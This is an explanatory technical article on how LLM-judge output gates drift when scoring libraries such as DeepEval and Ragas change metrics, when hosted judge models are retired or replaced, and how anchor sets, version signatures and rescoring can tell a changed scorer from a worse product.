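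BLEU has the same problem. Post reported in 2018 that scores from common configurations differed by as much as 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because of how the software split the reference into words. More recently, Ragas version 0.2.9 switched from the BLEU implementation in NLTK, a general language-processing toolkit, to SacreBLEU, which Post wrote. The change appears in the project's release notes, as republished by Safety, a service that checks software packages for security flaws.

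NLTK and SacreBLEU use different smoothing by default when they calculate BLEU. Suppose the assistant answers, "You may return shoes in the first 30 days for your money back." This answer shares sequences of up to three words with the policy, but none of four. NLTK doesn't smooth the zero count for four-word matches, so the score is about 0, while SacreBLEU smooths it and gives 0.19. With a threshold of 0.1, switching from NLTK to SacreBLEU would be enough to unblock the answer.

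Ragas 0.2.12 then added an option that makes BLEU ignore word sequences longer than the answer. If the answer and the reference are both "30 days", the answer scores 1 with the option on. With it off, the answer scores 0 because neither text contains a three-word sequence.

BERTScore, which compares meanings, depends on which language model represents the words and which of its layers the package reads. Raw scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so the package can also rescale them to (score − b) / (1 − b), where the baseline b is roughly the score of unrelated sentences. If b is 0.83, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.41. After rescaling, a threshold of 0.5 that used to pass almost anything would block this answer.

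### The scale that changed direction

Ip writes in *Introducing DeepEval 4.0* that the library started as "unit testing for LLMs". Its users ran it on test cases before a product went live, when there was still time to investigate a strange result. DeepEval's 2026 changelog, *2026* (2026), lists 20 releases between August and November. Many of the changes concern documentation or voice calls, but several altered scores.

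The most drastic change came in August with version 4.2.0, which the changelog lists as a breaking change. The changelog's August summary mentions "standard scoring conventions", and a later entry describes a notice that higher scores are now better for some metrics. These include toxicity, hallucination and bias, according to a comparison of the old and new documentation.

Confident AI used to define toxicity as the share of opinions that were toxic, and an answer passed if its score was low enough. DeepEval's *Toxicity* now uses the share that are not toxic and treats the threshold as a minimum. Confident AI used to define hallucination as the share of source texts that the answer contradicted. DeepEval's *Hallucination* now uses the share that agree with the answer, so a hallucination score of 1 is perfect. Bias also used to have a maximum threshold, while DeepEval's *Bias* gives the share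 of opinions that are not biased.

Suppose the shop wrote its own rule to block any answer with a toxicity score above 0.5. Under the old definition, a polite answer scored 0 and an answer full of insults scored 1. The upgrade reverses these scores, so the gate now blocks the polite answer and delivers the insults. The software raises no error because the score is still a number between 0 and 1.

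If this gate had the error rates from the earlier example, it blocked 320 of 400 bad answers and 480 of 9,600 good ones before the upgrade. Leaving aside scores of exactly 0.5, it now blocks the other 80 bad answers and 9,120 good ones. Customers see only the 800 answers that the gate used to block, and 40% of those are bad. The shop would probably notice within minutes, because its assistant would refuse almost every question.

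A quieter failure can happen if the shop relies on the library's own pass-or-fail result. The upgrade reversed that comparison along with the score, so the default threshold of 0.5 works as before. But suppose the shop had chosen a stricter threshold of 0.2, to allow at most one toxic opinion in five. The new version reads 0.2 as a minimum, so only one opinion in five has to be harmless:

| Toxic opinions out of five | Old score | Old result at 0.2 | New score | New result at 0.2 |
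|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | Pass | 1.0 | Pass |
| 1 | 0.2 | Pass | 0.8 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.4 | Block | 0.6 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.6 | Block | 0.4 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.8 | Block | 0.2 | Pass |
| 5 | 1.0 | Block | 0.0 | Block |

The gate now stops only answers in which every opinion is toxic. Good answers still pass, so customers have no blocked questions to complain about. The shop should have changed the threshold to 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A developer who tested the upgrade at the default threshold wouldn't have found the problem.

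Switching libraries carries the same risk. Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, also has a bias score, in which a higher score means more bias.

Some tools record the direction. Evaluators in Arize Phoenix, an open-source monitoring toolkit, have a "direction" setting, and metrics in lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, have a field called "higher_is_better". A gate that reads such a field can choose the right comparison after a reversal, although someone still has to convert the threshold. Both tools default to higher being better, so a developer who adds a toxicity score and forgets the field will record the wrong direction.

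### Small fixes that move scores

Breaking changes are labeled as such, but other changes that affect scores appear in the changelog as improvements or bug fixes. In version 4.1.10, also released in August, DeepEval reworded the prompts for three metrics because the old wording could trigger AI providers' safety filters. The changelog entry includes a warning that "borderline verdicts may shift slightly" but no figure. Even a slight shift can change the decision on an output that scores near the threshold, and Kim and colleagues' experience with reworded prompts suggests that the shift may not be slight.

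Two other fixes concern how G-Eval finds the score in the judge's reply, which it must do to read the probabilities. Before the August fix, it could look in the wrong place if the same number appeared in both the judge's reasoning and its final score. The November fix was for judges that write a score of 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0". Software that reads only the first token can mistake a 10 for a 1 and, after dividing by 10, report 0.1 instead of 1.0. A team that lowered its threshold because its judge seemed harsh might have been compensating for an error like this.

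Some fixes make old settings work for the first time. DeepEval lets developers arrange metrics in a decision graph, where each result can determine which check runs next. Until version 4.3.4, a G-Eval metric at the end of such a graph could silently lose its rubric and strict mode settings. A team that had already turned on strict mode may see its effect only after upgrading, as a sudden rise in blocked answers.

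The same release fixed a fault in G-Eval's cache, which stores earlier scores to avoid paying for them twice. The cache returned old scores even when the rubric had changed. A team could therefore have tightened its rubric, rescored its labelled answers and based a new threshold on the old scores. Live answers are nearly always new, so the gate would have scored them with the tighter rubric but compared those scores with a threshold based on the old rubric.

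An upgrade can also change the score a metric gives when there is nothing to measure. DeepEval's knowledge-retention metric checks whether an assistant remembers what the user has told it. If a short conversation contained nothing to remember, the metric used to score it 0. Since a fix in May, the metric scores such a conversation 1.0. A gate that blocked low scores would have stopped many harmless first replies before the upgrade and would deliver them afterwards.

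Default models change as well. DeepEval includes its own versions of the Ragas metrics, and until November these used OpenAI's old gpt-3.5-turbo as the judge unless the developer chose another model. They now use the library's general default, which has also changed. Confident AI once listed gpt-4.1 for the toxicity metric, and DeepEval now lists gpt-5.4. A team that never named a judge in its code will get a new one with the upgrade, and its scores may change for the reasons covered in the next section.

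An upgrade can also change what happens when there is no score. Before version 4.3.3, DeepEval raised a general error called RetryError when repeated calls to a judge failed. It now raises the provider's original error, which makes debugging easier. But suppose the shop's gate fails open by catching RetryError and delivering the answer. After the upgrade, the gate no longer catches the error, and the customer may get an error page. A judge outage could then take down the whole assistant.

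### One metric, three methods

In September, DeepEval added experimental support for Jev, the detector whose results on RAGTruth appeared earlier. Its faithfulness metric now has three modes under the same name. The default is the claim-by-claim method described earlier, with an LLM doing all the work. In hybrid mode, the LLM extracts the claims and Jev judges them. A claim counts as truthful if Jev gives it a probability above 0.65, as contradictory below 0.35, and as borderline in between. In the third mode, no LLM takes part. Jev reads the whole answer and the source, then responds to three questions, and DeepEval combines the results:

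score = (2 × all claims supported + no claim contradicted + degree of support) / 4

The default mode asks only for an absence of contradictions, while half the weight in the Jev-only formula rests on whether the source supports every claim. To see the effect, suppose that both judges are always right, that Jev answers the first two questions with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and that it reports the share of supported claims as the degree of support:

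| Answer | Default mode | Jev only |
|---|---|---|
| Four claims: two supported, one contradicted, one absent from the source | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Three claims: two supported, one absent from the source | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Ten claims: nine supported, one contradicted | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Any number of claims, all supported | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, all four answers pass in the default mode, but only the last passes with Jev alone. The first row is the shoe answer that falsely promises store credit. For a shop that wants to block unsupported promises, the Jev-only formula may well be better. It is also less sensitive to the length of the answer, because a single false claim removes three quarters of the score however many true claims surround it. But if a threshold was chosen in one mode, its error rates in the other are unknown.

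Developers can set the mode for a single metric or, with one command, for every metric that doesn't specify its own. If offline tests and the gate use the same configuration, someone who changes the default to make the tests cheaper could also change the gate. In hybrid mode, the LLM makes any decision for which the call to Jev fails, so Jev could judge one answer and the LLM an identical one.

### How Ragas changed faithfulness

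Ragas releases have changed both the text preparation and the prompts used to compute faithfulness. According to the release notes that Safety republishes, version 0.2.11 removed the code that split text into sentences. Version 0.2.13 changed the faithfulness prompt to keep single quotation marks out of the judge's reply, and version 0.2.14 changed the instruction for breaking an answer into statements.

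That last instruction can change how many statements the judge finds in an answer. A different count can move the score across a threshold, as the shoe answer showed, even if no verdict changes. The notes describe each change in one line, without before-and-after scores, so a team would have to measure the effect itself.

Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* explains that metrics used to return a plain number and now return an object containing the score and, optionally, a reason. Code has to call the metrics in a new way and read the score from the object's "value" field. Version 0.4 also rebuilt the prompt system and removed several metrics. The guide's code examples show a score of 0.85 both before and after the upgrade, but these scores are illustrative and were not measured.

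Old code that calls the new interface will usually crash, which is safer than a silent reversal. But many gates are built to keep running when scoring crashes. If the shop's gate fails open on any scoring error, one incompatible call will make it deliver every answer unchecked. The assistant will seem to work perfectly because no customer will see a blocked answer.

### What pinning a version fixes

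Teams can prevent surprise upgrades by pinning, which means setting the installation software to use one exact version of a package. Looser rules are common because many projects follow a convention in which only a change in the first part of the version number signals incompatibility. A team that accepted any version 4 of DeepEval would have received both the reworded prompts and the reversed scales. The reworded prompts arrived in 4.1.10, which changed only the last part of the number, and the reversed scales arrived in the next release, 4.2.0.

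Pinning the scoring library to an exact version keeps its prompts, formulas and defaults as they were when the team chose its threshold, but it doesn't fix the versions of the other packages the library needs. For example, version 2 of the software for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, renamed a field, and DeepEval crashed when it read tool results from that version. A team that uses DeepEval's metrics through MLflow and pins only MLflow may also get a new version of DeepEval. A lock file solves this by recording the exact version of every package, including those installed indirectly.

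Pinning the package version does not fix anything that runs on somebody else's computers. The provider can change the model behind a judge, and the default name for Jev, "jev-latest", strongly suggests that it will. Since May, DeepEval has also let developers fetch G-Eval definitions by name from Confident AI's server. If a colleague edits a definition there, a gate that fetches it will apply the new criteria even though the installed package is the same.

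Customers of hosted evaluation platforms don't install the scoring software at all. Langfuse warns users who move to its newer evaluators that their scores may change. An old evaluator could read fields from the record of a whole request, while its replacement may read values from a single step. The LLM judge would then receive different text even if its prompt and model stayed the same.

A team also can't stay on an old version forever. If the shop had pinned DeepEval 4.1.10 to avoid the reversal, it would lack a fix released in September, in version 4.2.4, for a flaw that could put secrets such as passwords for other services into the library's logs. To get that fix, the shop would have to accept the reversed scales. The pinned version also sends the Ragas metrics to gpt-3.5-turbo by default, and those calls will fail when OpenAI retires the model. Pinning lets the team choose when to upgrade,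 ideally after running both versions on the same stored examples.

### Version signatures

To reduce the confusion over BLEU, Post had SacreBLEU print a signature with every score. This short string lists the number of references, the treatment of capital letters, the method of splitting text into words, the smoothing and the software version. Two scores with the same signature come from the same calculation. The BERTScore package prints a similar string that names the language model and layer. This practice addresses a problem that Grusky found with ROUGE, where only 5% of papers listed their settings.

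To detect changes that could invalidate a gate's threshold, the team could store the scorer's signature when it labels answers and chooses that threshold. The software would compare the stored signature with the current one each time the gate starts. For an LLM judge, the signature would need to cover the package version, the full text of the prompts, the scoring mode, the judge's name and settings, and the direction of the scale. The full prompts are needed because someone could edit a definition on a server without changing the version number. If anything differed, the gate could switch to shadow mode and alert the team, or keep using the old scorer until someone had checked the new one.

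A signature describes the whole BLEU calculation because it all runs on the team's own machine. The signature for an LLM judge can include the name of the model the software requested, but a provider can change what runs under that name.

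## What happens when the judge model is replaced?

A hosted judge is available only as long as its provider keeps running it. After that, the gate gets its scores from a different model or gets none. Judge drift is a change in scores caused by a new judge model or scoring prompt. It can happen even when the scoring library and the threshold stay the same.

### Why no hosted judge lasts

Providers retire old models to make room for new ones. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes this to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public.

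Many teams that chose a judge model in 2025 have to replace it this winter. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, about fourteen months after its release, and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

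Teams may have little time to prepare. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but its schedule shows three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On OpenAI's developer forum, users complained about the missing notice in one thread title and, in another, asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

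A model's retirement date also depends on where the team buys access. Claude 3 Haiku retired on Anthropic's own service on 20 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives 23 August for the same model, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 10 September for most regions. GPT-4.1 had a retirement date of 14 October 2026 on Microsoft's Azure, three months earlier than at OpenAI.

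Requests to a retired model fail, so the gate has no working judge until someone changes the model. Microsoft avoids this for its standard deployments by upgrading the model automatically. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved their standard deployments to GPT-5.1, so a gate that used one of these deployments would have kept working with a judge from a later generation. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but then the deployment stops working on the retirement date.

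A judge can also change if its name is an alias, because the provider can point the alias to a new version. A reply in *Gemini 1.5 flash retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that the undated name "gemini-1.5-flash" pointed to the latest stable version. Using a name with a version number avoids this, but only until the provider retires that version.

Other teams switch by choice, usually to save money, since they pay for a judge call on every answer the gate checks. Old models can also become more expensive. On Bedrock, AWS lets a model's developer raise its price for the last months before the model is retired.

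Replacing the judge model may also require changing its settings. Many teams fix the temperature setting at zero, for example, but Anthropic removed that setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026. A request that still includes it returns an error.

A team can avoid forced replacement by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Renting the same model from a cloud provider doesn't prevent it, because AWS will stop hosting open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B on 30 March 2027.

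### The judges in DataRobot's list

DataRobot's customers can reach a judge in several ways. For two of them, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, DataRobot documents a fixed list of 13 models and supports no others. The providers' schedules show how old the list is:

| Judge in the list | Retired by its developer | Last end date listed for Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 21 July 2025 | None listed |
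| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both versions | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | None listed |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | 24 September 2025 | Not on Bedrock |
| Amazon Nova Lite, Micro and Pro | No date listed | None listed |

The Gemini date comes from Google Cloud's schedule. The list also includes Amazon's Titan and Google's chat-bison, which is older than Gemini.

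The list includes no current Claude or Gemini model. A customer whose gate calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Bedrock can't move to Claude Sonnet 5.5 by changing the name in the configuration file. The customer has to choose a model from another family, such as Nova Pro, or use a newer judge through another route, such as DataRobot's own gateway. Either way, the threshold in the file was chosen for a model that is no longer in use.

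### A judge as a measuring function

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are stricter, as many teams assume. They treat a judge as a function that turns a text x into a score:

score = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the text on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset that raises or lowers every result, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change affects a gate differently.

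If only b changes, all the scores move in the same direction and the texts stay in the same order. In the simplest case, where every answer scores half a point lower, the shoe shop could lower its threshold by half a point and make the same decisions as before.

If w changes, the order changes too. Suppose a judge rates the shop's answers on accuracy and tone. The old judge gives accuracy 70% of the weight, and the new one gives it 30%:

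| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| C | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

With the threshold at 7, replacing the judge makes the gate block output A, which it used to deliver, and deliver output B, which it used to block, although the average score is the same. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because the old judge gave A and C the same score and the new one gives them different scores.

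If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost every text the same score. The gate then delivers or blocks nearly everything, depending on which side of the threshold that score falls, and changing the threshold would not make the gate useful.

Zhang and Yang can't observe the criteria or weights inside a real model, so they infer from the scores which kind of change took place.

### Three replacements of open-weight judges

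Zhang and Yang used 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already scored the submissions for soundness and identified their weaknesses. Of the proposals, 48 were anchors, which every judge scores so that the judges' scores can be compared. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary proposals. The other 300 proposals formed a pool more like the proposals a judge would score in use.

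Zhang and Yang tested three replacements, each within one model family. Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 were updates that kept the same model size, while Gemma 3 to 4 was a new generation with slightly more parameters. They ran fixed copies of the weights, so no provider could change a model during the test. They also preregistered the work by recording their prompts and planned analyses before each stage produced any scores.

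The shifts in the table are in units of the scores' standard deviation (SD). Turnover is the share of proposals in the old judge's top 30% that are not in the new judge's top 30%.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

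Newer judges are not always stricter. The new Qwen gave higher scores than the old one, and the difference was mainly a uniform shift, even though the new Qwen mentioned about 0.8 more defects per proposal on average. A team that read only the written reasons might have concluded that the judge had become stricter.

It is unclear whether Gemma's average strictness changed, because the 95% confidence interval for the shift on the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. The average combines larger shifts in opposite directions, as the new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. That looks like an improvement, and the new Gemma's scores also matched the human reviewers' soundness scores better than the other five judges' scores did. But even if the new judge is better, the old error rates no longer apply. A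 gate with an unchanged threshold would block more weak texts and fewer strong ones, and the team wouldn't know how many of either.

The new version of Mistral lost resolution, giving 93% of the pool the same score. Its replies otherwise looked normal, each with a readable score and written reasons specific to the proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which the old version had failed to do. The fault lay in converting its assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, while the old version scored much the same with either wording.

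The 59% turnover overstates the effect of replacing Mistral. When Zhang and Yang scored the pool a second time with the old Mistral, 38% of its top 30% changed. The new Mistral tied on most pairs, so its top 30% depended largely on how the software broke ties. After allowing for the noise in each judge, Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 percentage points of turnover to replacing Mistral, 12 to replacing Qwen and 35 to replacing Gemma.

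### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

The same study covers two replacements of commercial models, where the provider controls the weights and could change them without users noticing. OpenAI's dated version of GPT-5.5, released seven weeks after that of GPT-5.4, was 0.45 SD stricter on the anchors and 0.73 SD stricter on 220 proposals from the pool. DeepSeek's more capable "pro" model, however, was 0.42 SD more lenient than its cheaper "flash" model on the same anchors with the same prompt, so a team that switched from pro to flash to save money would get stricter scores.

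Zhang and Yang also compared the judges' decisions at a fixed cut-off of 6, which is the closest they come to testing a gate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors and 32.7% of the pool. Both judges were good at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so a team that checked only that ability would have missed the disagreement.

For most gates, the share would probably be smaller than a third. GPT-5.4's average score on the anchors was 5.96, almost exactly at the cut-off, so a small change in scores moved many proposals across it. Most of a working product's answers should score well above the cut-off.

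### The effect on a fixed threshold

A short calculation shows what such shifts could do to a gate. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve and that the average lies one standard deviation above the threshold. The share of answers that the gate blocks is then

share blocked = Φ(−1 + shift)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and the shift is positive if the new judge is stricter.

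| Change in the judge | Share of answers blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9% |
| 0.33 more lenient (Qwen, pool) | 9.2% |
| 0.45 stricter (GPT, anchors) | 29.1% |
| 0.73 stricter (GPT, pool) | 39.4% |

The proportional change is larger for a gate that blocks few answers. If a gate blocks 4% at first, a shift of 0.45 toward strictness more than doubles that, to 9.7%.

To see which answers are affected, take the shop's earlier gate, which blocks 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. Suppose that good and bad answers each have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and that the new judge moves both groups by the same amount. For 10,000 answers a month, of which 400 are bad, and with the earlier costs of €2 for a false block and €8 for a missed failure, the results are:

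| Judge | False blocks | Missed failures | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 480 | 80 | €1,600 |
| 0.45 stricter | 1,114 | 39 | €2,540 |
| 0.33 more lenient | 232 | 122 | €1,440 |

The stricter judge catches 41 more bad answers but blocks 634 more good ones. The more lenient judge happens to save the shop money, because the old threshold was a little too strict for these costs. But 42 more customers a month get a bad answer without anyone at the shop having decided to accept that increase.

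These figures assume that the new judge shifts every score by the same amount, which the shop could correct with a new threshold. If the new judge also ranks the answers differently, the errors will differ in ways that the formula can't predict. A gate that uses a single yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust, so its team would have to rewrite the prompt or choose another judge.

### Same facts, different scores

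A newer model may score a text differently because it has more information about the subject. If so, giving the old and new versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma. They had a third model extract neutral facts from each proposal, then gave both versions the same list along with the text.

The facts reduced the gap by only 0.06 SD, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. Lists of general facts, with none about the particular proposal, reduced it by more, 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma. So the small effect apparently came from adding a list, regardless of its content.

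Giving the judge a list of the proposal's actual defects, based on the reviewers' findings, seemed to help with Qwen but did little for Gemma, and a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no benefit. When a sound proposal came with a list of another proposal's defects, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new Qwen by 0.30.

A faithfulness gate already gives every judge the same retrieved passages, but this experiment suggests that judges given the same text may still score it differently. The comparison is loose, though, because the passages in a faithfulness check contain exactly what the judge needs for its verdict, while Zhang and Yang's fact lists covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had found. Zhang and Yang deliberately kept judgments out of those lists.

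### Equal accuracy, different decisions

In an earlier study, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether new judges are more accurate. They followed two upgrade paths, one through four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other through four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They used four datasets with known labels, and in three of them the judge chose the better of two answers.

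After correction for the number of tests, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size significantly improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No step between MiniMax releases made a significant difference. On the one dataset where judges graded single answers, the largest Qwen3 matched 53% of the labels and the smallest matched 60%, but with 200 examples the difference could be due to chance.

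Two judges can be equally accurate but get different cases right, so the MiniMax result doesn't justify swapping one release for the next without checking. If each judge chooses correctly in 85 of 100 comparisons but they make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree in 30. The statistical test that Yang and colleagues used would find no difference between them, since it only checks whether one judge is right in more of the disagreements than the other.

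In their voting tests on LLMBar, five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model were barely more accurate than one (48% compared with 46%) because the model repeated its mistakes. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for all four of the models it lists for retirement here: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. If a gate blocks an answer only when both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reject it, following this advice would leave the gate with two votes from the same model.

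### When the judge stays and the answers change

A judge's error rates can change when the product gets a new model, even if the judge stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave three models extra training to choose the correct one of two answers. They trained these judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones.

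On competition-style maths problems, every judge was less accurate on the newer answers. The judges may have been out of date, or a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Comparing the original and retrained judges on the same answers gives better evidence of whether the judges were out of date. Judges trained on the newer answers did better in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, although one common training method brought only small gains. The retrained judges did about as well as the originals on the older answers.

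Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't been trained on. A shop that trained a judge on last year's questions about shoes could therefore see more errors when it starts selling tents, even if neither the judge nor the assistant has changed. Singh and colleagues tested only questions with a known correct answer, so the size of the effect on open-ended customer service is uncertain.

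Retraining is also becoming harder on some platforms. OpenAI will no longer let existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, and it shuts down a fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model. A company that uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as a judge will lose it on 14 January 2027 and won't be able to train a replacement on OpenAI's platform.

### From research proposals to live answers

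The exact shifts Zhang and Yang measured probably don't apply to a shop assistant, because they differed even between two kinds of text. In a second experiment, the same six open-weight judges reviewed 48 short Python programs, half of which had a bug. The new Mistral's scores were spread normally again, with only 31% on the most common value, though it was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old version. Qwen's shift nearly disappeared. A team that tested a new judge only on code would have approved the Mistral version that couldn't score proposals.

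The task also leaves a judge more room for interpretation than a faithfulness check does, because a proposal is about 3,000 characters long and gets one score for overall quality. The earlier evidence that judges match people better on narrow questions suggests that faithfulness verdicts would shift less than ratings for helpfulness or task completion when the judge is replaced, but none of these studies compared the two.

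Familiarity with the proposals might also have inflated the shifts. The new Qwen recognized 29% of the proposals it was asked about and the old one recognized 12%, whereas no judge has seen a live answer before. But the shift toward leniency was almost as large (0.29 SD) on proposals from 2026, so familiarity can't explain most of it.

Switching to a judge from another model family is likely to change more than an update does. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families on the same pool of proposals, average scores differed by up to 1.6 SD, and decisions at a fixed cut-off differed for up to 59% of proposals. A DataRobot customer moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Nova faces this kind of change.

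Zhang and Yang haven't tested replacing the judge in a live product. A team can measure how much its scores shift by having both judges score the same answers, but only while the old judge is still available. AWS warns that Bedrock customers may lose access to a model due for retirement if they don't use it for 15 days, so a team that switches before comparing the judges may be unable to make the comparison.

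## How can a changed scorer be told apart from a worse product?

Suppose the share of answers that the shoe shop's gate blocks doubles overnight, from 8% to 16%. Either the assistant's answers got worse or the scorer changed. The block rate is the same in both cases, but the effects on customers are very different:

| Per 10,000 answers | Before | Worse product | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
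| Bad answers written | 400 | 1,467 | 400 |
| Good answers blocked | 480 | 427 | 1,235 |
| Bad answers delivered | 80 | 293 | 35 |
| All blocks | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The third column keeps the judge's old error rates and raises the share of bad answers. The fourth uses the earlier bell-curve model and lowers every score by about half a standard deviation, close to the shift Zhang and Yang measured on anchors between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

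A wrong diagnosis does harm either way. If the judge changed and the shop rolls back its assistant, it loses a working release and the gate keeps blocking good answers. If the assistant got worse and the shop blames the judge, it may loosen the threshold and deliver even more bad answers.

People could find the cause by labelling 100 new answers. About 15 would be bad if the product got worse, and about 4 if only the scorer changed. But labelling takes hours. If the shop has kept old answers with their labels, it can check the scorer in minutes by rescoring them.

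### Rescoring stored answers

An anchor set is a fixed set of examples with stored human labels. For a faithfulness gate, each anchor contains a question, the retrieved passages, the answer and a person's verdict. Changes to the assistant can't affect this text. If the current scorer gives the anchors clearly different scores from the scores recorded earlier, the scorer has changed.

Ordinary test suites don't distinguish a changed scorer from a worse product, because the application writes new answers on each run. If a team upgrades its judge and its assistant together, a lower score could come from either. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes one such suite, a frozen set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically when the model, prompts, search ranking or documents change. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements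 Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. These suites are still valuable for catching harmful changes. In one of Commey's experiments, adding generic rules to a prompt cut a small model's passes on document-based questions from 26 of 30 to 9.

A team can tell a changed scorer from a worse product if it saves the product's answers. Scoring old answers with the new scorer shows the effect of the scorer change, while the effect of the product change shows up when the old scorer is used on new answers. The team should run the first comparison before upgrading the library or the judge.

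The comparison should cover blocking decisions as well as average scores, since two scorers with the same average can block different answers. Checking these decisions against the stored labels shows whether the new blocks are better than the old ones.

The number of anchors a team needs depends on the smallest change that matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of judge versions on student essays marked from 0 to 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Scoring the same essays twice helps because differences in quality between essays cancel out. Even with the lowest standard deviation in the study for changes in individual essay scores, 47 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is less than twice that,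 so a test with 20 essays could easily miss it.

Some regression tests for a scorer need only an edited answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates edits that reverse an answer's meaning, which should flip the verdict, and edits that keep the meaning, which should not. Edits that keep the meaning include paraphrases, new formatting, and longer or shorter versions. For the shop, changing "may return shoes" to "may not return shoes" should turn a pass into a block, while "You have a month to send them back" should still pass. Testing the original answer alongside the reversed one would also expose a reversed scale, because the original would fail and the reversed answer would pass.

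### A test for planned replacements

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls on anchors that include both sound and flawed examples. It checks for the three kinds of judge change in a fixed order:

| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
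| Has the order moved? | The old and new rankings agree less than either judge's rankings agree across two runs | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of decisions at the cut-off differ | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The order matters because a judge that has lost resolution can also have a different average, and a team that checked only the average would try to recalibrate the judge. For a gate, rescoring means running the new judge on labelled answers and choosing a threshold from scratch.

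Kendall's τ (tau) addresses the second question. It is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. The rankings from old and new Gemma had a τ of 0.51 on the larger pool of proposals. When each version scored that pool twice, the τ between its two rankings was 0.70 for old Gemma and 0.82 for new Gemma, so random variation can't explain all of the difference between the versions.

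Zhang and Yang call the thresholds a proposal. They chose the thresholds by convention and formalized them after some of the data existed. They then applied the fixed thresholds to the GPT and DeepSeek replacement judges, and both came out healthy but in need of recalibration.

However, those two trials used only the first and third questions. On the GPT anchors, the τ between versions was 0.85, lower than each version's τ with itself (0.89 and 0.92). A team following the full test in order would have stopped at the second question and rescored. All three open-weight replacements also fail that question, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change of origin. The trigger makes no allowance for chance differences, so a team would probably need to add one.

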